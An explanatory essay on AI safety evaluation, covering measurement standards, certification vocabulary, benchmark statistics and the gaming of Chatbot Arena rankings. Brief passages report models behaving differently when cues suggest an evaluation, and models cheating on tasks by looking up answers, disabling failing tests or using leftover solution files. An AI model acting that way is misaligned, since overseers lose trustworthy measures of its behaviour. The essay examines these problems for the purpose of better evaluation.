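# Measurement standards, leaderboards and certification in AI safety evaluation

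## How a test result becomes a ranking, a certificate or a decision

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. A tester usually gives a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Developers test their own models before release and let some outside organisations do so too. Universities and government institutes also run their own tests. Consistent methods "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide that NIST, the US standards agency, kept open until the end of March 2026.

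A test result can be published as a measurement report, a leaderboard ranking or a certificate. People easily confuse these because they may be based on the same number.

An invented case shows how a ranking, a certificate and a decision can differ. A buyer wants to build a product on a language model and worries that the model will help users commit crimes. A tester sends 500 hazardous requests, such as for help with a weapon or a break-in, to each of two models. Model A gives 30 unsafe answers (6%) and Model B gives 25 (5%). The buyer will accept at most 7%, or 35 unsafe answers on this test.

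### The words for the test

An evaluation is a planned test of an AI system, meant to support or refute a stated claim about it, such as the claim that a model seldom helps with hazardous requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. For this claim, it could be 500 hazardous requests and a rule that separates unsafe answers from safe ones.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, uses "evaluation" differently, to mean the set of tasks itself. It notes that others often call that set a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity. The guide comes from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members, nine countries and the European Union, previously called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Keeping the two words apart is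 useful because the same 500 requests can be used in any number of evaluations.

The construct is the property the tester wants to measure, in this case readiness to help with a crime. Because nobody can observe it directly, NAAIMES asks testers to define the construct precisely before they start, to name what the definition leaves out, and to measure any components separately. A model's readiness to help with fraud may well differ from its readiness to help with explosives, and a single percentage would hide the difference.

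A protocol is the full set of procedures for one evaluation, including which items to use, how to format the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score and analyse its responses. Two testers who send the same 500 requests under different settings are using the same benchmark with different protocols, and they can get different results. A measurement standard is a published, versioned document that specifies how to run and report a kind of evaluation, but not which result is good enough.

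That last separation has a close parallel in computer security. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (Kunz, Haas and colleagues, 2026) divides each security metric into a long-lived part, with its identifier and description, and a short-lived part, with the target value. In the example, the share of unsafe answers to these 500 requests would belong to the long-lived part and "at most 7%" to the short-lived part. A stricter buyer could set the limit at 1% without changing the test.

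### The words for the verdict

An older vocabulary, which grew out of the certification of manufactured goods, covers everything that happens once a limit exists. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain it jointly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a need or expectation that somebody has stated. The buyer's 7% becomes a specified requirement as soon as the buyer writes it down. The assessment can also show that the product does not meet the requirement.

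ISO/IEC's definitions classify an assessment by who performs it. Testing a model is first-party work when its developer does it, second-party work when a buyer does it, and third-party work when the tester is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control still does first-party work.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that companies can "almost dictate terms" to the outside organisations that test their models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, disclosed that it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, one fewer than agreed. The voluntary standard under which it made the disclosure states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A short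 deadline limits the value of SecureBio's independence, though it does not by itself make SecureBio a first party.

Attestation means issuing a statement that someone has shown the requirements are met. ISO/IEC calls it declaration when the first party issues the statement and certification when a third party does. The standard has no name for what a buyer produces by checking a model against the buyer's own limit.

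An accreditation body accredits the organisations that certify and test, such as the certification body that certifies model A or the laboratory that ran the 500 requests. ISO/IEC's draft *Conformity assessment — Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025) defines accreditation as a third-party attestation that a conformity assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. In the European Union, national accreditation bodies do this under a 2008 regulation, quoted in European Accreditation's *What is accreditation?*. A laboratory's accreditation covers only its own work, not the models it tests, which may be very unsafe.

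The word "evaluation" needs care because it has a narrow technical meaning in product certification: choosing what to examine and finding out its characteristics (the selection and determination functions). Review of the findings comes later. ERA's *Evaluation*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces this definition from the relevant standard. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a working draft on AI systems, describes evaluation as determination plus review, and raises the question of whether to write "assessment" instead. This departs from the standard's definition, and procurement officers will probably make similar mistakes with the term.

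### From the run to the decision

Getting from the 500 requests to the buyer's signature takes up to five steps: running the test, reporting the measurement, comparing systems, attesting that a requirement is met, and deciding. Rankings and certificates both draw on the measurement, but a certifier does not need a leaderboard, and the buyer can decide directly from the report. Each step drops some information that later readers cannot recover from that step's output alone.

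The run shows only that these versions of A and B returned these answers to these requests under these settings. Developers and outside evaluators run most tests, and public bodies run some. NIST, for example, announced a voluntary programme called AITE that was to begin testing submitted models in summer 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

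A test leaves out a good deal of what it is meant to measure, even before anyone counts the answers. A model's readiness to help with a crime is measured with 500 requests that somebody chose, and real users will phrase theirs differently. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI systems, told NPR how hard it is to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. The test can also change the behaviour it measures. NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest an evaluation, and that it may pick up such cues without mentioning them in its output.

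Next the tester writes up the measurement. An evaluation report is the record of what the tester examined, how, with what result and with what uncertainty. Cut down to its core, the report in the example reads:

> Models A and B each answered 500 hazardous requests under the attached protocol. Model A gave 30 unsafe answers (6%), and Model B gave 25 (5%).

When a thousand answers are reduced to two counts, a vague hint and a full set of working instructions each add one to the total. NAAIMES considers summary figures useful for headline comparisons but insufficient on their own. It asks testers to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, the logs of any AI model that graded the answers, and a record of the model version, provider, code and settings. Without that record, the logs may be impossible to interpret later. The "system cards" that companies publish with new models often mention evaluation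 results, but NPR found that they can give little detail about how testers reached them.

NAAIMES sensibly leaves the interpretation of results, such as whether 6% is a lot, outside the scope of its guide. The guide also deals mainly with capabilities and excludes tests of whether models refuse requests, so the example uses its vocabulary and record-keeping practices but does not follow the guide itself.

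A leaderboard operator takes the scores and sorts them. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by score, and its claim is comparative:

> 1. Model B (5% unsafe)
> 2. Model A (6% unsafe)

The order is meaningful only if both models were tested under comparable conditions. NAAIMES says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. Readers can't tell from the rank alone which scoring, prompts and settings were used.

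A ranking also leaves out how safe each system is. If A had given 300 unsafe answers and B 250, B would still rank first, though both would be too unsafe for any sensible buyer. The gap in the example is five answers out of 500, which may be chance, and the table doesn't show how many versions a developer tried in private before submitting one. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) call rankings "snapshots in time". They argue that a score stays useful only while the benchmark is unsaturated (it still separates the best systems) and uncontaminated (the systems have not trained on its items). They trace much of the confusion in the field to people treating the different purposes of builders, users and scientists as interchangeable. A builder checking that an update broke nothing hardly cares about the absolute score, a user choosing among models hardly cares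 about last week's version, and a scientist wants to know what a model can do in general.

Certification starts from the limit. A certification body reviews the evidence, concludes whether it demonstrates fulfilment of the requirement, and then issues its statement:

> Model A, in the version tested, meets the requirement of at most 7% unsafe answers under the attached protocol.

On the raw counts, model B earns the same certificate as model A. The certificate does not show that A passed with five answers to spare and B with ten, so it omits the difference that the ranking showed. The ranking, however, did not show whether either model passed. How close to the limit a model can come and still safely be given a pass depends on the uncertainty of the measurement. PJLabs' *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a set of training slides, notes that the international standard for testing laboratories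 requires them to use a decision rule when they report a pass or fail. A decision rule determines how an uncertain measurement is turned into one of those results.

Readers tend to infer more from a certificate than it supports. ISO/IEC cautions that the assurance in a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. It covers only its stated object, which may not be the model. The ISO/IEC working draft distinguishes certification of an AI system as a product from certification of an organisation's management system, meaning the way it sets objectives and handles risk. A developer could hold a management-system certificate without anyone having tested how its model responds to hazardous requests. The draft records an objection to relying on this kind of certification, because the organisation defines its own objectives and assesses its own risks, possibly to a lower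 standard than outsiders would accept.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model in isolation cannot support every safety claim about its developer, because risk also comes from computing hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. They want outside auditors with access to non-public information to examine the whole organisation. They also warn that audit conclusions may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", so they propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding and letting it lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Older certification practice uses a related method called surveillance, in which assessments are systematically repeated to keep a statement valid.

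The last step is the decision, a term with two meanings here. ISO/IEC uses it for the certifier's conclusion that someone has or has not demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements, while the buyer's decision is whether to buy. The buyer's decision adds no new claim about the model, and it depends on things that no test covers, such as the price, the likely users and the damage that one unsafe answer could do. El Filali and Bedar assign these considerations to risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and settles what an organisation will accept, whereas evaluation finds out how often failures occur. The 7% came from the buyer's view of risk, and the 6% and the 5% came from the test.

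So the buyer might take B because it ranks first, or A because it is cheaper and has passed. A buyer who read the logs might reject both after finding that a few of the unsafe answers were detailed enough to act on. Developers face a similar choice before a release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations at that stage feed a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing. The final decision is a yes or no, so unless someone files the reasons with it, nobody can tell a year later whether 7% was a considered limit or a guess.

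| Product | Claim made | Issuer | Reader | What makes it out of date | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement report | A gave 30 unsafe answers to 500 requests and B gave 25, under this protocol | The tester: a developer, an outside evaluator or a public body | Specialists, certifiers, buyers with technical staff | A new model version, new settings or new safeguards; the record of the old run stays true | Missing details, so that nobody can check or repeat the test |
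| Leaderboard | B scored better than A on this test | The leaderboard's operator | The public and anyone choosing a model | New models; a saturated or contaminated benchmark | Readers take a high rank for an acceptable level, or a tiny gap for a real one |
| Certificate | A meets the stated limit of 7% | An independent certification body | Buyers, insurers, regulators | A change to the model or to the requirement; a lapse in surveillance | Readers take a narrow pass for a general guarantee of safety |

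## What a measurement standard fixes

Model A's 30 unsafe answers and model B's 25 depend on choices made before testing began about which requests to send, what settings to use, and how to grade the replies. A measurement standard records those choices so that another tester can make the same ones. Two public documents from 2026 attempt this for language models. NIST released the first, a draft guide numbered AI 800-2, on 30 January. NAAIMES finished the second in July, building on the NIST draft and adding advice for outside testers. It still cites the January draft, so NIST had probably not issued a final version by then.

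### Guidance, consensus standards and law

Both documents are guidance, which testers may follow in part or ignore. NIST describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The network's members hope that agreeing on good practice will make their evaluations easier to compare, according to the UK AI Security Institute's announcement *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

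A consensus standard is one whose text a committee has agreed on. The main international committee for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC in which national delegations negotiate the text. The ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI systems consists of consensus standards. Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI would become one only once the delegations agree on a text.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes how guidance can become a consensus standard. NIST writes a preliminary text and submits it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and SC 42 takes it up, NIST has no more say over the result than any other contributor. NIST planned to leave technical detail out of this text because the field is "developing too rapidly" for it. For now, then, the guidance has more detail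 than a standard of this kind on how to set up a prompt or grade an answer.

Legislatures and regulators set legal requirements, and they can also make a voluntary standard binding by citing it in a rule. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between the two, since companies choose whether to sign it. NAAIMES points out that the code requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the set-up), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

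NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced another draft guide, AI 200-2, in August, with comments open until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation following the draft builds its own assessment in four stages, which Corporate Compliance Insights lists as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The American National Standards Institute's notice, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". AI 200-2 is not a measurement standard, because two companies could both follow it faithfully without sharing a single test item. Their assessments may suit each of them, but nobody could compare their scores.

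### Objective, construct and items

The first thing to settle is the purpose of the test. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST wants evaluators to document what they are measuring and how the result will be used. According to UK AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute goes further and advises evaluators to name the decision, the person who will make it, and the results that would change the next step. The buyer can do this easily, because a 36th unsafe answer rules a model out. A tester who can't think of a result that would change anything probably shouldn't spend money on the test.

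The objective determines the later choices. A buyer who wants to know how often ordinary customers will get unsafe answers needs tests that use ordinary requests and default settings. A government worried about a determined attacker needs testers who try hard to break the model. The metric also depends on the objective. In NAAIMES's example of a hiring tool, an employer afraid of missing good candidates should look at how many of them the tool finds, while an employer with too many weak candidates should look at how many of the tool's picks are good.

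A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. NAAIMES asks evaluators to explain why their tasks and metrics fit their definition of that property, to compare the benchmark with existing tests of similar properties, and to discuss its limitations.

The buyer's test doesn't show whether a model gives few unsafe answers because it is cautious or because it is incompetent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) compares GPT-2 with GPT-5, which is better at nearly everything but may count as less safe because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. If model B knows less chemistry than model A, its lower count of unsafe answers is weak evidence about its willingness to help with a crime. A standard for this construct should therefore require tests of both willingness and ability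 in the same subjects.

The tester then picks the items. NAAIMES recommends reviewing them by hand where possible, checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and preferring a diverse set so that a quirk shared by many items can't skew the result. Keeping questions or answers private lowers the risk that a model has trained on them.

Existing safety benchmarks cover a narrow range of risks. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 tested only known risks with preset triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Another 33 searched for new instances of risks already understood, and two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. A standard can require testers to list what a benchmark leaves out, though it can't make them foresee new kinds of risk. Such a list takes very little effort to write, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks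 spelled out these gaps.

### Prompts, settings and elicitation

A model can behave quite differently at different settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and NAAIMES warns that answers still vary at zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and increasing it usually raises scores and costs. Providers may also serve the same model with a shorter memory for the conversation or with its numbers stored at lower precision, which can make it less capable. NAAIMES says evaluators should record all these settings and state whether the model's safeguards were on. According to Smith's account of the NIST draft, internet access needs particular care because a model with a browser may look up the answers. The harness, the software that sends the items and collects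 the answers, can also change a score.

When a test covers several models, choosing the settings is harder than recording them. Giving every model the same prompt protects the tester from accusations of favouritism, but the prompt may suit one model better than another, in which case the test partly measures the fit between prompt and model. Giving each model the prompt that suits it best brings the scores closer to what each can do, but the scores then also reflect the tester's effort and skill in prompting each one.

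NAAIMES bases the choice between common settings and tuning for each model on the purpose of the test. That leaves a practical gap, because many readers want to compare what models are capable of. One sensible compromise would be to standardise the effort instead of the prompt, giving each model the same number of practice items, staff hours and computing budget. Another would be to publish two scores, one under common settings and one after tuning, so that readers could see how much the tuning mattered.

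Elicitation also explains why a capability test gives a lower bound. If a tester gets a model to write a working piece of attack software, the model can do it. If the tester fails, the model may lack the ability, but the prompt may also have been poor, the budget too small, or a safeguard in the way. Somebody more skilled or more patient might succeed later. The buyer's test also gives a lower bound. Model A gave unsafe answers to 6% of the plain requests, and an attacker who rewords each request until something works will get unsafe answers more often.

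The lower bound can fail if the model has memorised the answers or if the tester tuned the prompts on the items used for the final score, because either can raise the score above the model's real ability. NAAIMES calls failing to keep tuning and final test items separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends setting aside two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for a final test set that nobody looks at until tuning is over.

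This reduces precision. If the buyer's tester kept only 125 of the 500 requests for the final run, the result's uncertainty would double, and a 6% score would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%. However, NAAIMES says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets matters more. A tester with 500 requests would be better off tuning on 100 and keeping 400 for the final run.

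### Scoring

Evaluators increasingly use another language model, working from a written grading scheme, to decide which free-text answers are unsafe. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and measuring how often they agree.

Scoring errors can distort more than the average score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service benchmark with mistakes in its answer key. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools) that confidently gave a correct answer could be marked wrong, which made it look overconfident. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, nearly all the agents were better at predicting their own failures than they had seemed.

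The tester must also say how to combine several attempts at the same item. Suppose the tester sends every request to model A ten times. The average over all the answers would still be about 6%, and this measure suits a buyer with ordinary customers. A buyer who expects attackers to keep retrying is better served by counting a request as unsafe if at least one of its ten answers is unsafe. If A has an independent 6% chance of giving an unsafe answer on each attempt, this score rises to 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰). If A always fails on the same 30 requests and never on the others, the score stays at 6%.

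Most safety benchmarks leave out severity. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or only on the share of answers that met a yes-or-no criterion. Only 36 distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels used.

Yu and colleagues also propose weighting failures by how often real users make each kind of request. They multiply the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 98% of self-harm requests and 85% of requests for sexual content. People ask for sexual content far more often, so by this formula the model fails to refuse about 9 such requests per 1,000 queries, against roughly 1 in 90,000 for self-harm. (The paper's table gives about 1 in 800 for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs.) The weighting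 is useful for estimating exposure, but it would be a poor guide to rare requests with terrible consequences, where severity matters much more than frequency.

Cheating is the scoring problem that the guidance resolves least. NAAIMES lists ways a model can score highly without solving the task: searching for the answers online, disabling a test that its code fails, or finding a solution file left in the testing environment. It explains how to prevent and detect cheating but does not specify what score to give a run in which the model cheated.

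Results can vary widely when a standard doesn't fix how to score cheating. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's figure was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest figure is over 20 times the lowest, although the model and tasks were the same.

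A strict rule that scores cheated tasks as zero is defensible because the model didn't solve them, but it could understate the ability of a model that might have solved them honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Setting either rule in advance would be better than choosing one after the results are in. Until testers agree on a rule, a time horizon reported without its cheating rule is close to meaningless for a model that cheats this much.

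### What 500 answers can show

Both guides ask for a statement of uncertainty with every result. For a simple percentage the usual starting point is the standard error, which estimates how far the result would typically stray if the tester drew a fresh set of 500 requests of the same kind. For model A it is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, here from 3.9% to 8.1%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. The buyer's limit of 7% is inside A's interval, so A's true rate could be above or below it.

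Whether Model B's interval includes the limit depends on the formula. The interval given here runs from 3.1% to 6.9%, just under the limit. Wilson's interval, a common alternative that behaves better for small percentages, runs from 3.4% to 7.3% for the same 25 answers, which includes the limit. A protocol that asks for "a 95% confidence interval" without naming the method therefore lets the tester choose between these results.

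The two models can't be told apart. If they had answered separate sets of requests, the one-point difference would have an interval from about −1.8 to +3.8 points. To detect a true one-point gap four times out of five, the tester would need roughly 8,000 requests per model. NAAIMES recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before the run, when it can still affect the budget.

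A and B answered the same requests, so a tester should use a paired comparison, which counts only the requests on which their results differed. If both models failed on 20 requests, then A alone failed on ten and B alone on five, a split that a fair coin could easily produce. In the case most favourable to B, A failed on every request that B did, plus five more. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in 16, which is too often to meet the usual one-in-20 standard. So however the failures overlap, these data do not show that B is safer.

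These calculations assume that the requests are unrelated. Suppose the 500 requests instead asked about 50 crimes, each worded ten ways. A model that helps with one wording will often help with the next, so ten wordings of one request provide less information than ten unrelated requests. If results for wordings of the same crime had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 1.1 to about 2 points.

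### These requests, or all requests like them

"Model A gives 6% unsafe answers" can refer to the 500 requests in the test or to all requests of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential similar items "generalized accuracy". The best estimate may be nearly the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

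Two extreme versions of model A show why. The first always gives unsafe answers to the same 30 requests and never to the other 470. Repeating the test always gives exactly 6%, so there is no uncertainty about the rate for these 500 requests. But repeats don't reduce the uncertainty about the wider population, since another 500 requests might include 20 or 40 that get unsafe answers.

The second version has a 6% chance of slipping on every request. With one attempt each, the standard error is 1.1 points for both questions. With ten attempts each, it falls to about 0.3 points for both. Real models are somewhere in between. In general, if p is the chance of an unsafe answer to a given request, n the number of requests and m the number of attempts at each, the squared standard error for the wider population is

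(variance of p between requests) / n + (average of p(1 − p)) / (n × m).

For the fixed set of requests, the first term drops out. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) therefore gives the right standard error for the wider population, but usually one that is too large for the fixed set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes the simple average the same way.

Keller and colleagues recommend a further tool, the generalized linear mixed model. Other fields use it routinely, but few AI evaluators do. A simple version for the buyer's test would be

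log(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + request effect.

The left side is the log-odds of an unsafe answer, a scale on which effects can be added while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The model effect is a model's general tendency to give unsafe answers, and the request effect is a request's tendency to elicit them from any model. The statistician treats the request effects as random draws from a bell curve. Suppose model A has a 6% chance of an unsafe answer on an average request. Its chance is 32% on a request two units higher on this scale and under 1% on one two units lower. Averaging over the whole curve gives the estimate for the wider population of requests.

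Items often come in families, and the statistical model can also account for that. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares versions of Google's Gemini on 428 items, using a random effect for each item and another for each of the nine subtests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses an effect for each prompt in an analysis that includes two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench.

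Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier models with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates, but for generalized accuracy the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals and the simple average gave the widest. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. A buyer who cares about the wider population can treat such a pair as tied.

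The request effects showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either people and models find different questions hard or the labels are wrong, and both possibilities are a concern for a tester who picks "hard" items by label.

The method also separates the two kinds of failure in the extreme versions of model A. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical validity, a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On the table task, results varied more between questions but were steadier across repeated attempts at the same question. On the logic task, models more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A safety team can find and fix failures that recur on the same questions, but scattered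 failures may require a change to the whole system.

The extra precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, which the method provides some ways to check. Generalized accuracy refers to questions similar to those in the benchmark, so a buyer who relies on it must also make the more basic assumption that customers' requests will resemble those questions. They may not resemble them at all, and no statistical method removes that assumption. The three benchmarks in the study also test ability, so the results show that the method works on exam-like questions, but its value for safety tests still needs to be studied.

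### What the two guides leave out

NAAIMES limits its guide to existing automated tests. Besides interpretation and refusal tests, the guide excludes the design of new tests and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also excludes tests of agents, of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and of uplift (how much a model adds to what a person could do without it). UK AISI reports that the network will turn to agents next.

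The NIST draft covers analysis and reporting more fully and advises evaluators to qualify their claims, but it too is mainly about automated tests of what models can do. Princeton University researchers object that this focus leaves out reliability, such as whether an agent does the same thing twice and whether it can tell when it is about to fail. In more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, they found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They are promoting their own framework and call the findings preliminary, but their request for repeated runs is easy to defend given the two versions of model A.

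So neither guide properly covers the buyer's question, which is about propensity and refusals. This gap is awkward for AI safety, where many claims are about what a model will do and not just what it can do. NIST has begun to fill part of it with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened a draft on uplift for comment on 24 November. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

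### Can a standard define a contested property?

A critic could accept all the statistics and still object that safety is the wrong sort of thing to standardise. People agree on what it means to get an algebra problem right, but they dispute which answers are harmful, to whom, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The critic would say that a committee that writes one view of harm into a standard is passing off a political choice as a measurement.

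This objection draws partly on Yu and colleagues, who describe safety benchmarks as normative, because they involve judging a model's potential for harm, and sociotechnical, because harm depends on who uses the model and where. For example, the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it useful to a poisoner. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

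DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, shows the difficulty in practice. It has 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from those of experts, and the models usually answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Whether answering is a failure depends on the question. Scale's research lead gave the synthesis of a protein as an example, and a model that refused all such questions would be useless to many chemists with legitimate purposes.

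Political scientists have long used measurement theory to measure democracy, even though they disagree about what it is. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* (Chouldechova et al., 2024) adapts their approach to AI. The tester starts with a broad, disputed idea, writes down one explicit definition of it, turns that definition into a procedure for labelling answers, and applies the procedure to actual answers. The same steps apply to the setting of interest and to the metric.

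The buyer's broad idea is "helping with a crime". One explicit definition might be "giving instructions that a person without training could follow, and could not find with a simple web search". The grading scheme and the count of 30 follow from that definition. A critic who thinks the definition is too narrow can then have the stored answers graded again under a wider one. Distrust of the grader is a separate complaint with a different remedy. Yu and colleagues also recommend more measurement theory for safety benchmarks, rather than less benchmarking.

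A standard for measurement reports can require every tester to publish a definition of harm without imposing one on everybody. This approach works less well for rankings and certificates. Two models scored under different definitions cannot be meaningfully ranked, and a certificate needs a single requirement to certify against. Somebody therefore has to choose the definition, and skill in measurement gives a standards committee no special authority to make that choice.

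## Public leaderboards and ratings

A leaderboard operator picks one definition, one benchmark and one way of adding up the results on behalf of every reader. The operator then ranks all the models on a single scale and publishes the order. Customers and journalists notice who is on top, so developers benefit from a high rank and start working towards it.

Rewarding developers for a high rank changes what leaderboard scores mean, because it gives them a reason to prepare for the specific requests in the test. A buyer who tests two models in private can assume that neither developer did this, but the operator of a famous leaderboard can't. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

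### Scores from votes

Chatbot Arena began as an academic project in 2023 and became the standard public ranking of chatbots. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The votes record what people prefer, which may differ from what is safe. For example, a visitor who wants help with a break-in will probably vote for the model that gives it.

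Ranking the models by their share of wins would punish those that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. A computer looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes as likely as possible, and Arena converts them into points:

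score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β.

Leaving ties aside, a 100-point lead on this scale means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model in 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead means 51%. The method can also compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If X beats Y 64% of the time and Y beats Z 64% of the time, X is 200 points above Z and should win 76% of their battles.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), a critical audit of Arena, explains when such predictions fail. A chain of battles has to connect all the models, with wins in both directions between any two groups, or the votes don't determine a unique set of scores. Conditions also have to stay the same. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left the site early earned its score on a different mix of prompts. Finally, the sampling has to be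 unbiased, meaning that the battles behind each score fairly represent how the model performs. A developer who tests several versions and publishes only the best result breaks this condition, even if every vote is honest.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Most of the audit's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest. They combined about 2 million recorded battles with the site's published scores for 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Those records left out unreleased models. To find them, the team ran 5,864 battles of its own from January to March 2025 and asked each model who it was. (Arena discards the votes from any battle in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have distorted the scores.)

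Developers often test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. They could see the private scores and publish only the model they liked best. "The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 10 of these private models on the main leaderboard to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misstate who made them.

LMArena denies that this was favouritism. According to its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and infer that only some developers knew about the option. They may be right, but academic labs also have fewer variants to test, which could explain why none were found.

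The main dispute is over the size of the advantage, and the paper's own figures conflict. A summary box gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten private variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that argues the operator's side, responds to a claim of 100 points from 20 variants, so the figure in the box is probably left over from an earlier draft. The simulated scores came from a bell curve, and a wider curve produces a bigger gain. The note's main objection is that the researchers chose the width themselves.

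Some of the gain from choosing the best variant is luck, and some reflects real differences between variants. If the variants are identical, it is all luck. After 3,000 votes, an Arena score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the highest score among 50 identical variants will on average be 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points with a rougher formula, and LMArena gets about 11 from its own simulation, so they differ little on the effect of luck.

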